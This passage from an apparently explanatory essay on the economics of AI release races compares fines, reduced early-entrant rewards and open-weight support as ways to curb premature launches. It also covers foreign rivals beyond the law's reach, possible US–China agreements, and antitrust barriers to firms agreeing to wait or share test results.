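| 80 percent | $4 million | $8 million |
| 70 percent | None needed | $1 million |
| 60 percent | None needed | None needed |

Cutting the early entrant's share by ten percentage points replaces about $7 million of the fine. Unlike a fine, this cut doesn't depend on detecting a failure or on the firm being able to pay, and it gives nobody a reason to hide anything. Where testing is poor, it has the same drawback as a fine, because firms that lose the reward for going first may all wait for somebody else's public test.

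Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Customers with a cheap alternative are less tied to the first company they buy from. Rules that let users take their data and settings to a competitor might have a similar effect.

They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that AI systems become less alike. Since similar products can encourage both racing and waiting, more variety would reduce the race without creating as much pressure to wait. Followers would also learn less from one firm's failure, so they would have to do more of their own testing.

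Support for open-weight models conflicts with the reason for slowing releases, because no developer can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. If the first model with a new dangerous ability is open, that ability is first tested on the whole world. A government could avoid much of this risk by supporting open versions of abilities that closed models have already offered for some time without serious trouble. Customers would still have an alternative, though a weaker one.

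Where firms wait too long, a government would want to reward the first firm rather than penalize it, as American law rewards the first company to challenge a drug patent. The government may need to reward going first with one product and penalize it with another from the same laboratory, so a single policy will often be wrong for one of them.

### Rivals the law can't reach

A penalty that applies to only one of two rivals can shift profit to the other. Suppose one firm in the same example is American, the other is foreign, and a $16 million fine for early failures applies only to the American firm. The American firm now waits whatever its rival does. The foreign firm knows this and launches alone, so its expected profit rises from $13.0 million to $21.8 million, while the American firm's falls from $13.0 million to $4.2 million. The public still has a 58 percent chance of getting an unsafe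 product in the first period.

The obvious fix is to apply the rule to everyone who sells in the country, wherever they are based, as the EU's AI Act does. This works reasonably well for a company that runs its model on its own computers and wants customers there. It works much less well for open weights, because a developer with no office or assets in the country can post them online and ignore a fine. It also does nothing about an accident abroad whose harm spreads across borders.

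How much foreign competition matters depends on how far ahead the regulated firms are. If American developers lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei believes, a rule that delays a release by two months leaves them in front, but an 18-month delay probably doesn't. Foreign competition is therefore a stronger objection to a long approval process than to a short one or to a fine that a careful developer expects to avoid.

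Choi and colleagues conclude that avoiding a global race to the bottom may require cooperation between the United States and China, which they compare to the agreements that limited nuclear risks during the Cold War. A shared rule would remove the exempt firm's advantage in the example, but each government would have to trust that the other was enforcing it. An agreement on release dates would be fairly easy to check because releases are public. But a country could respect the dates while its developers raced ahead in private, since training and internal use are much harder to see. As in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint lasts only if each side can discover secret progress quickly, which would require inspectors or reliable monitoring of large computing centers.

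### Why firms can't simply agree to wait

In the worked example, both firms would earn more if they promised each other to test before release. Competition law makes such a promise risky. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, partly by setting dates before which none would install it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust fumes. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

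Those companies were holding back cleaner technology, whereas AI developers would be holding back a risky one. American courts may not think this difference matters. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, which it thought was a question for Congress. The agreement on limits that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to make could face the same objection. A conditional public promise, such as "we will wait if they do", also carries some legal risk, because American regulators have acted against companies for inviting rivals to collude even when nobody accepted.

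The safest solution is a law that requires firms to wait, because they then don't need an agreement with each other. Congress could also exempt agreements about safety tests and release dates from antitrust law. It would have to keep the exemption narrow and let a regulator supervise the talks, or the largest developers could use the talks to fix prices or set standards that newcomers couldn't afford to meet.

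Sharing test results is easier to defend than agreeing on dates, because each firm still decides when to launch. It may also be worth more: in the second case, where tests are poor, firms that pooled their results and held back had an expected payoff almost three times that of firms that launched early. Firms that pool results learn much of what they would have learned from a rival's public failure, without any firm having to fail.
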